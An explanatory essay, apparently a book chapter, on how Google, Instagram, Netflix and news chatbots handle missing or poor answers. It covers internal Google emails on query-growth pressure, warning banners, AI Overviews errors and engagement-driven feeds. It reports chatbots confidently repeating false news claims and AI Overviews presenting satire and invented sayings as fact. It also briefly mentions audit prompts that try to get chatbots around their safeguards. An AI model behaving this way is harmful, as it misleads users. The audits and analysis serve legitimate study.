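When a bug made Bing's results worse, people searched more and Microsoft earned more. In an email he wrote in March 2019 but never sent, Ben Gomes, then the head of Google's search engine, listed ways to get the same effect on purpose and argued against them. Google's advertising side wanted more searches, but Gomes thought the number of searches was a bad way to judge a search engine. A year later Google began telling some users that it had found no good match for what they typed.

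### Why better search can mean fewer searches

Google's search is free to use and makes money from the advertisements on the page, so each extra search is another chance to sell a click. In early 2019, Google's finance and advertising teams were pressing the search team to commit to growth targets. The search team's managers discussed this in Ben Gomes's *Getting ridiculous* (2019), an email thread that became exhibit UPX2044 in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

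One proposed goal was a 2% increase that year in commercial queries, which are searches by people who may want to buy something. Shashi Thakur, who led a large part of search engineering, pointed out that helping people finish a task faster could reduce these searches in the short term. He compared Google to a shopping mall, where each store is a task, each product a shopper looks at is a search, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. If the mall helps people find things quickly, they look at fewer products per visit but have more reason to come back. Thakur expected this to bring more searches eventually, but he couldn't promise a figure for 2019.

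Nick Fox, the head of product for search, suggested that the team needn't count such improvements against the target. Thakur asked how that could work, since it was the same product and the same user. Fox also tried to explain the ads team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory. He wrote that the ads team would control the price of the widgets and the search team the quantity, and that the ads team felt it was the only one trying to raise revenue.

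Fox still preferred the search team's approach. He complained that the other way of working could leave phone users with two and a half screens of ads, though he acknowledged that it also made revenue grow strongly. Findings by Google's own researchers had earlier persuaded the company to halve the ads on its mobile search pages, but the argument evidently continued.

Kohavi and colleagues used a formula to split Bing's searches into three factors, and it also shows why the two sides could disagree about the same improvement. The version here replaces sessions with needs (things a person wants to find out or do) and uses invented numbers. Suppose that Google improves its spelling correction.

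| | Before | Just after the improvement | Later, if people come back more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Needs per person | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Searches per need | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Needs brought to Google | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Searches | 300 | 240 | 300 |

The improvement at first reduces the number of Google searches by a fifth. People have to use Google for 25% more needs before the count recovers, and a team with a target for the current year may not be able to wait.

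No one had settled this question when the 2% figure was left out of the company's official goals. It was left out because a colleague, Ellen West, worried that a leak would raise investors' expectations and asked for its removal.

### The email Gomes didn't send

On February 5, 2019, Jerry Dischler, a Google advertising executive, declared a "code yellow", the company's term for a problem that needs urgent attention. In an email that the U.S. Department of Justice released, he warned that revenue for the quarter was likely to fall well short of expectations, partly because growth in searches was "significantly behind forecast". He asked the recipients not to share the message, since Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

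Gomes wrote to Fox and Thakur the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He wasn't against growth, and he was fine with his team helping to find out why the number of searches was falling short. But he didn't want the team to help make up lost revenue, and he was concerned "that growth is all we are thinking about".

The emergency lasted seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering" with fixing the revenue problem. RPM is revenue per thousand searches, so the ads team had made more money from each search. Search volume was still weak, and Raghavan told Gomes that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

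This annoyed Gomes, and he drafted a reply, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023), a list of trial exhibits, dates to March 23. A Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* quotes the main passage. Google could easily increase searches in the short term in "user negative ways", Gomes wrote, and he gave three examples:

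- turning off spelling correction, so that people have to retype their mistakes
- turning off improvements to ranking, so that people who don't find an answer try again
- putting refinements, meaning suggested follow-up searches, all over the page

The first two would deliberately do what Bing's bug did by accident. He added that if the company wanted to do that, it should discuss it.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes said under cross-examination that he had been "proposing things that we would never do" and had written the draft partly to get the annoyance off his chest. He said he showed it to Fox and Thakur but didn't believe he had ever sent it to Raghavan. Gomes was testifying for Google, so he had a reason to play the draft down, but its text supports his account. It describes the easy ways to increase the number of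 searches as "almost all bad", and the emails show no sign that anyone took up the suggestions.

In a more worrying sentence of the draft, Gomes wrote that using searches as a launch metric, a number that helps decide which changes to release, would have "a subtly bad effect" even if Google decided against the bad things. He didn't explain how in the passages read in court, but there is a plausible mechanism. Engineers test many changes, and each slightly raises or lowers the number of searches. If the company favors changes that raise it, the company is more likely to drop a feature that answers people at the first attempt and keep one that leaves them slightly unsatisfied, even if nobody intends this.

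A message that nothing good was found is at risk in the same way. It lowers the count of searches because some people who read it will stop searching, even though stopping is often the right decision.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that neither its advertising systems nor the advertisements shown for a search affect the ordinary results. Gomes testified that advertisers can't buy a better place in those results, and that the ads team also wanted users to stay for the long run. Even if these statements are true, a shared growth target could still influence which improvements the search team works on. In the draft, Gomes complained that most of his team's new staff had gone into projects "that are growth oriented".

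### Counting needs instead of searches

Google then replaced the number of searches with a count of "semantic user needs". Bloomberg reported that Gomes and Raghavan met and agreed to stop using the old measure. In court, Gomes confirmed the new measure but was less definite about whether the agreement came from a meeting with Raghavan or some other process.

Software groups searches with similar meanings within one visit and counts each group once. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two searches for one need. A search for a restaurant in Washington would normally count as a second need. In the table above, the new measure stays at 200 when the spelling correction improves, so the improvement no longer looks like a loss. Gomes said the count of needs "should go up even if queries go down".

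Like Bing's count of sessions per user, the new measure does not rise when people have to search twice for the same thing. It also reduces the penalty for admitting that Google has no good match, because the visit still counts as one need if the person then gives up.

But it would count as one need if Google had shown a convincing wrong answer instead. The measure counts the questions people bring, whether or not they find what they came for, and Gomes told the court that it doesn't quite measure the experience of searching. A bad answer would lower the count only if people noticed and brought fewer questions later.

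The pressure for more searches continued after March. In May 2019 Anil Sabharwal, who ran Google's Chrome browser, wrote to Dischler about a shortfall in searches and whether to undo a product change, according to emails released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). He was working to "clawback" part of the shortfall, but warned against short-term gains "that hurt us a lot more in the long term".

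### Whether worse results would cost Google money

Google would have little to gain from Gomes's list if bad results drove users away, but the court's August 2024 ruling suggests that this risk is small. The case was mainly about Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, but Judge Amit Mehta first had to decide whether Google had monopoly power. The evidence he relied on included an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

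Mehta also noted that Google changed its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere, which he thought only a company with monopoly power could do. The Federal Trade Commission makes much the same argument in its pending case against Amazon.

The study shows that Google could keep its revenue even if its results got worse. It doesn't show that Google made them worse, and keeping the same revenue is no reason to build a worse product. But the study suggests that Google would lose less money than most companies by hiding a failed search. If so, whether Google warns people about poor results depends more on its internal measures and on what its staff think is right.

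### "There aren't any great matches"

Google introduced such a warning in the US on April 23, 2020. In *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, Tucker (2020) said it would appear when Google "hasn't been able to find anything that matches your search particularly well", and acknowledged that sometimes the information isn't on the web. Google would add alternative searches and tips for rewording where possible, and people could still look through the results and judge for themselves.

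Google launched a gentler version of the message than the one it had tested. Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips For Queries That Do Not Return* (2020) describes an earlier version that hid the results until the user clicked a button. At launch, the results appeared below the message and the tips.

Tucker's post doesn't give a reason for the change. The button made the warning almost impossible to miss, but it also got in the way of people whose answer was on the page. Wikipedia's long not-found notice had caused a similar problem by pushing good results off the screen. Showing the results under a clear message is disclosed substitution, and it probably suits most people better, provided they read the message.

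The notice also needn't reduce the number of searches much, because someone who might have given up can click on one of the suggested searches. These suggestions are useful when the original search was badly worded, but less so when what the person is looking for doesn't exist.

The 2020 message was about relevance, but a page can match a search perfectly and still be nonsense, which is the usual problem in a data void. In 2022 Google added a notice for searches where it lacked confidence in the quality of the results. The two were easy to confuse because the 2020 message said there were few great "matches" and the 2022 notice said there were few great "results". Google had also added a notice in 2021 for breaking stories whose results are changing quickly.

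### How often the notices appeared

The best outside evidence comes from Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. To find searches likely to trigger a rare notice, they collected social media posts that linked to a page of search results, such as a post inviting people to look something up. They ran all 1.4 million different searches from these links on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and recorded which notices appeared.

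| Notice | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not many great matches | 14,062 | 13,348 | 12,468 |
| Not any great matches | 59 | 58 | 44 |
| No documents matched | 0 | 0 | 6,081 |
| Not many great results (low quality) | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Results changing quickly | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of searches with any notice | 1.00% | 0.95% | 1.29% |

About 1% of the searches brought up a notice, and nearly all of the notices were about relevance. Google almost always chose the softer wording. It said there weren't *any* great matches in only about one search in 25,000.

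The rise in September came from a notice the researchers hadn't seen before, which said that the search "did not match any documents". Google showed this notice when it found no results, along with a few generic suggestions such as "weather tomorrow". In five cases the page had no matching documents but still carried an advertisement.

Longer searches were the most likely to get a relevance warning, as eBay's experience with long queries would suggest. Warnings about low-quality results appeared mostly on results pages full of unreliable sites, and were also more common when the search contained words linked to conspiracy theories.

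The warnings never appeared when a search included an advanced command, such as "site:", which limits the results to one website. A search for "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com" returns pages only from Natural News, a site that scored zero for quality on the scale the researchers used, and Google showed no warning. Omitting the warning is defensible when the user typed the command and so chose the site. But these searches came from shared links, and someone who follows one may not notice that another person chose the source. DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival, shows users when such a filter is active, but Google doesn't.

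The low-quality notice was also inconsistent, so two people who typed the same search on the same day could have come away with different ideas of how far to trust the results. Of the 301 searches that had the notice in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March, and 74 other searches had gained it. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 searches 73 times, about every four hours. Forty had the notice every time, 166 never had it, 90 had it only some of the time, and five returned no results. The search "mrna prions", which brought up anti-vaccine articles, had the notice 56 of the 73 times.

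### The notice that disappeared

Low-quality notices fell from 0.021% of searches to 0.015%, and then to none. Robertson and colleagues found little evidence that the notices had become unnecessary because Google's August 2024 ranking update had improved the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the websites in the results rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 over the whole study.

They also checked the searches that used to show the warning. Among those with a warning in both of the first two waves, average quality fell slightly, from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September. Quality improved in a smaller group flagged only in March. But a search about "vril lizards", mythical parasites from a conspiracy theory, still returned much the same sites as before, now without a warning.

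Robertson and colleagues concluded that Google had either stopped using the notice or made the test for showing it extremely strict, but they didn't establish why. A commercial motive isn't an obvious explanation, since few advertisers are probably competing for people who search for parasite lizards. Other guesses are that Google thought the notice too erratic to keep, or didn't want to judge websites shortly before a presidential election.

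Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* still described the notice in August 2026. It says people might see "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" and advises them to try more general words or come back later. The notice may still exist but be very rare, Google may have brought it back, or the page may be out of date.

### How many data voids went unmarked

Even when it was most common, the notice seems to have covered only a small part of the problem. Robertson and colleagues trained a program on the 301 flagged searches and 903 others to identify searches that deserved a notice, based on the words of the search and the websites returned. Counting only searches the program identified with at least 90% confidence, they found 58 times as many data voids as notices in October 2023 and 29 times as many in March 2024.

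These multiples are less reliable than they look. One in four searches used to train the program had a notice, compared with about one in 5,000 in the full collection. When notices are that rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Wrongly flagging just 1% of ordinary searches would produce about 14,000 false alarms, and the program flagged only about 16,000 searches in October 2023. The 90% cutoff should have kept the error rate below 1%, but people checked only the 20 searches that each version of the program scored highest. The estimated share of data voids also fell from 1.16% to 0.44% in five months, which is hard to reconcile with the small change in average quality.

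A simpler method that doesn't depend on the program gives a similar answer, though. If we call a page a data void when its websites average 0.5 or less for quality, 0.83% of searches qualified in October 2023, about 40 times the number with notices. This method has a weakness too, since only 17.9% of the pages Google flagged would count as data voids. Google was evidently looking at something other than the sites' average reputation. Many poor pages probably carried no warning, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact multiple.

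The study can't establish how often ordinary users meet a data void. It used searches that people had shared for others to make between 2006 and 2023, mostly in English, and the researchers ran them from one location. Robertson and colleagues give a figure of 38.5 million data voids a day across Google, but warn that their sample doesn't represent real searches. They also didn't observe any users, so they don't know whether people read the notices or believed the pages less because of them.

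### AI Overviews and the advice to eat rocks

A list of bad pages at least lets people see where the information comes from. Google had been moving away from lists for years. Gomes told the court that slow connections on early smartphones led Google to develop featured snippets, which copy the part of a web page closest to an answer and display it above the links. In AI Overviews, which Google launched in the US in May 2024, a language model reads the results and writes its own answer.

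Within days, people were sharing screenshots of an overview that answered the search "How many rocks should I eat?" by advising at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in *The Onion* that a geological software company had reposted on its website. In a blog post at the end of that month, Liz Reid, Google's head of search, called this a data void. Few web pages had treated the question seriously, and almost no one had searched for it before the screenshots spread.

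The joke closely matched the search, so it would not have triggered a warning about relevance. In an ordinary list of results, the newspaper's name and the headline's style might have shown readers that it was a joke, but the overview removed both and kept the claim. Robertson and colleagues expect language models to make data voids harder to identify for this sort of reason.

Reid wrote that Google had become better at detecting nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an overview, and had limited its use of satire and advice from forum users. It had also restricted overviews for kinds of search where they hadn't proved helpful, added refinements for health questions, and aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

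Several of these changes make Google abstain without telling the user. The user normally sees only the ordinary results, and can't tell whether Google found nothing reliable, avoids the subject by policy, or didn't think an overview was needed.

Later tests suggest that Google still detected nonsense inconsistently. In April 2025, *Wired* and others reported that people could invent a saying, add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which an overview explained as meaning that you can't trick the same person a second time. That interpretation is plausible, but the answer let users believe that the saying was real. People shared the funniest failures, so these examples don't show how often Google correctly withheld an explanation.

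The Pew Research Center studied AI summaries more systematically, using the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. The share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for searches of ten words or more. In the study by Robertson and colleagues, long searches were also the most likely to bring up a warning about poor matches. Both features therefore have to deal with long searches, but this doesn't show that Google writes summaries where it should give warnings, because many long searches are clear questions with good answers. Pew's figures also don't show how often a summary relied on weak sources.

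Sometimes Google withholds an overview only after someone complains. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex and other differences, which could lead a sick person to think they were well. Google then removed the overviews for the exact questions the newspaper had quoted, but slightly different wordings still produced them. Someone using one of those wordings would not have known that Google had withdrawn its answer to almost the same question.

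## Instagram and Netflix: when the feed ends or the title is missing

Google warns people when the results don't match their search well. People who open Instagram usually haven't asked for anything in particular. A recommender, software that predicts what each person will like, chooses and orders the posts. It can run short when the accounts a user follows have posted nothing new, or when none of the remaining posts are good enough to show. Netflix uses a recommender too, but people also search it, often for films it doesn't carry.

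### Why a feed doesn't stop by itself

However poor the available posts are, one of them always ranks first. Instagram's parent company, Meta, was still called Facebook when its engineers published a simplified version of the score they used to rank recommended posts, in Facebook's *Designing a constrained exploration system*:

value of a post = (chance of a like)^a × (1 − chance of "not interested")^b

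The weights a and b set how much each prediction counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both weights are 1. On Monday the best unseen post has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance that the user taps "not interested", so it scores 0.098. By Thursday the user has seen all the good posts, and the best remaining post has a 2% chance of a like and a 10% chance of "not interested". It scores 0.018, but it still goes to the top of the screen.

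The feed needs a separate rule to make it stop. One option is a minimum score, like the cutoff Walmart added to its embedding search. A minimum of 0.05 would end the feed on Thursday, but it could hide a friend's post about a funeral, which many people would want to see even though few would "like" it. Another option is to track what the user has already seen, which doesn't require judging quality. Instagram chose this option in 2018.

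### From "You're All Caught Up" to Suggested Posts

Instagram's *Introducing "You're All Caught Up" in Feed* (2018) announced a message for users who had seen every post from the last two days. Instagram said it added the message because people found it hard to keep track of which posts they had seen. A month later, in an announcement about managing time on its apps, Facebook (2018) listed the message among its tools for giving people more control. News reports later described it as a measure against addiction, although the first announcement didn't mention time spent on the app.

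The feed continued past the message with older posts and ones the user had already viewed, so people could keep scrolling but had little reason to.

In August 2020 Instagram added Suggested Posts from accounts the user didn't follow below its end-of-feed message, so users could keep scrolling. "It's like an extension of your feed," Robby Stein, who led Instagram's consumer products, told CNN in *Instagram wants you to keep scrolling even longer*. The new posts came with advertisements, according to Engadget's *Instagram's suggested posts will keep you scrolling forever*.

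This was disclosed substitution. Instagram first told users, truthfully, that they had seen the recent posts from accounts they follow, and then showed them substitutes. A shop would do the same by writing "We don't carry MTM watches" above a list of other brands.

### How Instagram finds a suggested post

The engineers' account includes a sample of the instructions that gather candidates. It works roughly like this:

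1. Take up to 30 things the user has liked.
2. Find accounts similar to the ones behind those likes. The software learns similarity from behavior, so two accounts are close if people tend to interact with both.
3. Collect up to ten posts from each similar account.
4. Remove posts that another model considers unsuitable for recommendation.
5. Rank the rest, then mix them so that they don't all come from the same starting point.

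Even one similar account per like would produce up to 300 candidates. If a user has liked too little for this to work, the software looks at which accounts the user's liked accounts follow. A completely new user gets popular posts. Facebook describes several ways to find more candidates when there are too few, but no score below which Instagram would show nothing. The filter in step 4 checks whether a post is suitable for recommendation, not whether this user would enjoy it.

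The engineers' guiding principle was "Feels Like Home": scrolling through the suggestions should feel like scrolling further down the ordinary feed. They prioritized accounts similar to those the user already saw there, and matched the feed's freshness and its mix of photos and videos. This probably made the suggestions better. It also made it easier to forget that the ordinary feed had ended, since after a few screens users would know these posts were a substitute only if they remembered the message.

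### Did people want the feed to continue?

Instagram said it had noticed that some users who reached the end of their feed then went to the search bar or to Explore, a separate page of recommendations. Others closed the app. Instagram presented Suggested Posts as a convenience for people who wanted to keep browsing.

That is a reasonable case for the first group, who were looking for more posts anyway. But the suggestions also appeared to the people who would have closed the app, and Instagram didn't say how large either group was. If time on the app rose afterward, the total wouldn't show how much of the increase came from people who found what they were looking for more easily and how much came from people who had been about to stop.

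Critics thought the second group was the point. Masters of Media's *You're all caught up* (2021) argued that the message used to imply it was time to stop using the app, until Suggested Posts removed that meaning. Engadget suspected that the real motive was competition with TikTok. Instagram was worried about TikTok. At an antitrust trial in 2025, its head, Adam Mosseri, discussed internal estimates from 2019 that attributed about 23% of a drop in Americans' time on Instagram to TikTok, according to TechNode's *Instagram CEO says competing with TikTok is a matter of survival* (2025). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in 2026 that when people put the app down, Meta is "not going to make any money", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

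The judge in that antitrust case, James Boasberg, ruled in November 2025 that Meta was not a monopolist. He found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the Instagram and Facebook of a decade earlier, according to *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025). He relied partly on Meta's own experiments, which he took to show that users are drawn to videos from strangers, whatever they might say they want. The published ruling redacts most of the details, and Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* points out that outsiders can't tell whether the experiments measured satisfaction or only use.

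That matters because people can keep scrolling and wish they hadn't. Meta's 2019 research, quoted in a complaint by the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, described teenagers who "wish they could spend less time caring about it". The state chose the quotation to win a lawsuit, and the quotation is about Instagram as a whole, so it doesn't show how people felt about the posts below the message. But it is a good reason not to treat continued scrolling as proof that people wanted the feed to continue.

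### The feed in 2026

Instagram's recommendations began as a substitute for when users ran out of posts from accounts they follow, but they now appear before that point too. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, distinguishes recommendations "within Feed" from those "after regular Feed". Recommendations now make up most of the product. Only 7% of the time people spend on Instagram goes to content from friends, according to the court's findings in PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*.

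The software still predicts whether a user will like what it shows. It also predicts how likely the user is to scroll to the next post, and to keep scrolling for a certain time after seeing the first one. One of its signals is the number of recommended posts the user has viewed, including those at the end of the feed. Scrolling past the end therefore gives the system information about what to show next time, though Meta doesn't explain in its description how much this counts.

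Instagram users can get something close to a feed with an end by choosing "Following", which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, without recommendations. They can also snooze recommendations, hide ones that contain certain words, or mark a post "Not Interested", which stops the system from showing posts by that author. Meta says some of these options may not be available to everyone.

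### Netflix and the films it doesn't have

A subscriber who types a film's name into Netflix is asking for that film, so a substitute can be wrong in a way that a suggested Instagram post can't. *Challenges in Search on Streaming Services* (Lamkhede and Das, 2019), written by two Netflix employees, estimated that at least 13% of Netflix searches were for titles outside the catalog and reported that about 75% were attempts to find a video by its title. If all the searches for missing titles were among that 75%, about one title search in six was for something Netflix couldn't show.

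The cause is usually licensing, which differs from country to country. Even long-standing subscribers don't know what is available where they live.

To recognize such a request, Netflix has to know about titles it doesn't have. Lamkhede and Das suggested checking each search against an index of all known films and shows, but warned that keeping the index accurate in every language takes a lot of resources. Short searches make the problem harder. Netflix updates its results with every letter typed, and on televisions, where typing with a remote control is slow, the median search was three characters long. Three letters may match several titles, some available and some not, so a message saying that a film is unavailable would often refer to one the viewer wasn't looking for.

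Choosing a substitute is also difficult. Recommenders often learn that two films are similar because the same people watch both, but nobody has watched the missing film on Netflix. eBay's researchers could look up old listings for a sold-out item, but a title Netflix has never carried has no such history. Lamkhede and Das found that using only facts such as genre and cast gave worse results, because they don't capture how people choose. Some subscribers who searched for "sharks", perhaps hoping for *Jaws*, ended up watching the *Piranha* films, which is a decent outcome unless they wanted *Jaws* specifically.

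Netflix's engineers didn't want subscribers to "hit a dead-end", and described blending exact matches and recommendations into one ranked list. They listed "whether to and how to message the user about unavailability" as an unsolved problem, because the message was difficult to design and they didn't know how it would affect "the users' perception of the service".

The second concern is at least partly commercial. A subscriber who reads "We don't have this" several times a month learns how much is missing, and may decide to pay for a different service. The paper leaves open whether to hide the fact that a title is missing, and it gives no wording for a message. It dates from 2019, so it can't show what subscribers see now.

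Netflix can also frustrate users by not telling them that a title is missing. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), a study of app reviews, found Netflix users complaining that search returned only "irrelevant results". Some of them may have been looking for films that Netflix didn't have. Without a message saying so, a list of other films makes the search look broken.

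### Experiments with stopping points

Researchers have tested several ways to interrupt a feed or take it away, and they have mostly measured time, attention and annoyance.

The simplest approach is to remove the feed. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) compared people's use of Facebook before and during a period without its newsfeed. Without it, the average visit fell from 72 seconds to 56, but the number of visits and the total time didn't fall significantly. The test covered only 14 people, so it could easily have missed a modest change. One participant said they still spent a lot of time on Facebook, messaging people instead of scrolling. In another group, reminders of the user's own goal reduced daily time as well as the number and length of visits.

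In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) kept the feed but made 30 people react to each post before they could see the next one. Participants remembered the posts significantly better than with an endless feed, but most found having to react frustrating.

Apps themselves usually prefer reminders. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, compared three kinds over seven days with 104 people who used TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, their Android app randomly did one of three things:

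- It showed a pop-up suggesting a break.
- It made the screen gradually harder to see.
- It made the phone vibrate more and more.

The pop-up got people to stop soonest, especially impulsive people. But those who kept scrolling soon rated it much worse, while ratings of the fading screen stayed steady. Every condition included an interruption, so the comparison doesn't show how long people would have scrolled without one. An earlier week-long study of 72 people, *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), used a pop-up modeled on those of TikTok and Instagram. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, sleepy people in that study were more likely to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it.

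An optional reminder also reaches only the people who turn it on. At one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's Take a Break feature, according to an internal document shown in court (Michigan Public, 2026). Mosseri testified that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Meta had told the public that more than 90% of people who turned the feature on kept it, as The Next Web notes in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*. The two figures can both be true, because the 90% covers only people who had turned the feature on. Instagram turned it on by default for teenagers in late 2024.

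None of these experiments tested the effect of honestly telling users that nothing is left. A 15-minute reminder appears whether the next post is from a close friend or a stranger, so users can't learn from it what is left. Instagram could test whether "You're All Caught Up" works by showing some users the suggested posts with the message and others the same posts without it, then asking both groups whether they thought they had seen everything from their friends.

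### Regulators and the endless feed

European regulators spent 2026 on the question of time. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission issued three preliminary findings about feeds, none of which is a final decision:

| Date | Company | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
| July 10 | Meta | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations on Instagram and Facebook |
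| November 6 | TikTok | A "For You" feed that leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including harmful ones |

In July the Commission said Meta should turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement. It considered Meta's existing time tools too easy to dismiss (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The November finding on TikTok went further on ranking, with regulators wanting the platform to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). Officials told journalists that the finding was their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin,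 *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026).

Both companies reject the findings, and each could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Some lawyers also doubt the reasoning. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the July finding "contestable". The planned Digital Fairness Act could add clearer rules.

These findings are about compulsive use and harm to health, and a company could address them without being more candid. A feed that stopped after 50 posts without explanation would prevent endless scrolling, but users wouldn't know whether they had missed anything. A feed that truthfully announced "nothing new from your friends" and then went on forever would be candid but wouldn't prevent endless scrolling.

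Meta settled with U.S. state attorneys general in August 2026 for up to about $17.2 billion, without admitting liability. Under the terms described in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day, a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and longer pauses at 60 and 90 minutes. According to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, Béjar objected that time limits leave the recommendations unchanged, and compared the limits to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day.

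One term that does affect the recommendations requires Meta, by late December 2026, to let teenagers choose a home feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow or have friended, in chronological order. Meta must offer the choice every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect an answer. This feed will run out of new posts, sometimes within minutes. The definition of the feed specifies the source and order of posts but lets Meta decide what to tell a teenager who reaches the last new one.

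## News questions: chatbots that stopped declining to answer

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten leading chatbots with questions about false news claims. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions and repeated the false claim 18% of the time. A year later, they declined none and repeated false claims 35% of the time. NewsGuard reports these figures in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and calls the change a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, but repeated more falsehoods.

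Chatbots clearly did decline less. It is much less clear that this caused the extra errors.

### What NewsGuard asked

For each audit, NewsGuard picks ten false claims that are spreading online. It writes three prompts about each one, so every chatbot gets 30. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the three styles:

- An "innocent user" asks neutrally about the claim.
- A "leading prompt" assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details.
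- A "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

The Decoder quoted one question from August 2025 about whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". That claim came from a Russian influence operation.

Analysts give each reply one of three grades. A debunk refutes the claim. A non-response neither refutes nor repeats it (for example, "I cannot provide an answer to this question"). Misinformation repeats the claim, even with a warning to be careful.

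In August 2025, the share of replies that repeated false claims ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Google's Gemini was at 17%, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat at 37%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot at 40%, and Perplexity at 47%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so ChatGPT gave only one more false reply than Copilot, but Pi gave 17 and Claude three. All of the chatbots answered every question, so willingness to answer can't explain the gap between Pi and Claude.

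### Whether answering more caused the errors

If chatbots declined 31% of the questions and repeated falsehoods on 18%, they must have debunked the other 51%. By August 2025 that share had risen to 65%. False claims rose by 17 percentage points and debunks by 14, together replacing the 31 points that had been non-responses. The simplest reading is that chatbots began answering questions they used to decline, and got slightly more than half of them wrong.

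Perplexity is an exception to this reading. In August 2024 it debunked every claim, as The Decoder notes, and a year later it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 replies. Those false replies couldn't have replaced non-responses, because it had none in 2024. Across all ten chatbots, false replies rose from about 54 to about 105 out of 300, so Perplexity accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Claude's rate of false replies didn't change, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

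The choice of months matters too. The last column of this table shows how often the chatbots were wrong when they answered.

| Audit | False claim | Non-response | Debunk | False, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
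| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The July 2024 figures are from the first monthly audit, as reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The peak is from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). The audits from March to July 2025 included an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek.

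Non-responses fell fairly steadily, while false claims rose and fell without a clear trend. August 2024 has the lowest rate of false claims in the table, so almost any later month would look bad beside it. Between July 2024 and July 2025, non-responses fell from 29% to 5% and false claims from 30% to 20%. Someone who compared those two months could argue that chatbots became more accurate as they declined to answer less often.

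Much of the swing probably comes from differences in the ten claims tested each month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the chatbots did well in July because there were fewer fast-moving stories. In June, the claims covered the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, and the news moved faster than the fact-checks that chatbots could find.

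Web search may also have caused both changes. A chatbot that can look up yesterday's news has less reason to decline, but it can also find a fake news site and repeat its claims. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots with search were increasingly citing unreliable sites with trustworthy-sounding names. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and with and without permission to decline.

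### Three reasons to decline

A non-response isn't always abstention. A chatbot may decline because it doesn't know, and in 2024 many chatbots did so by citing their knowledge cutoff. The cutoff is a poor reason to decline once a chatbot can search the web, so it is partly good that these replies have disappeared.

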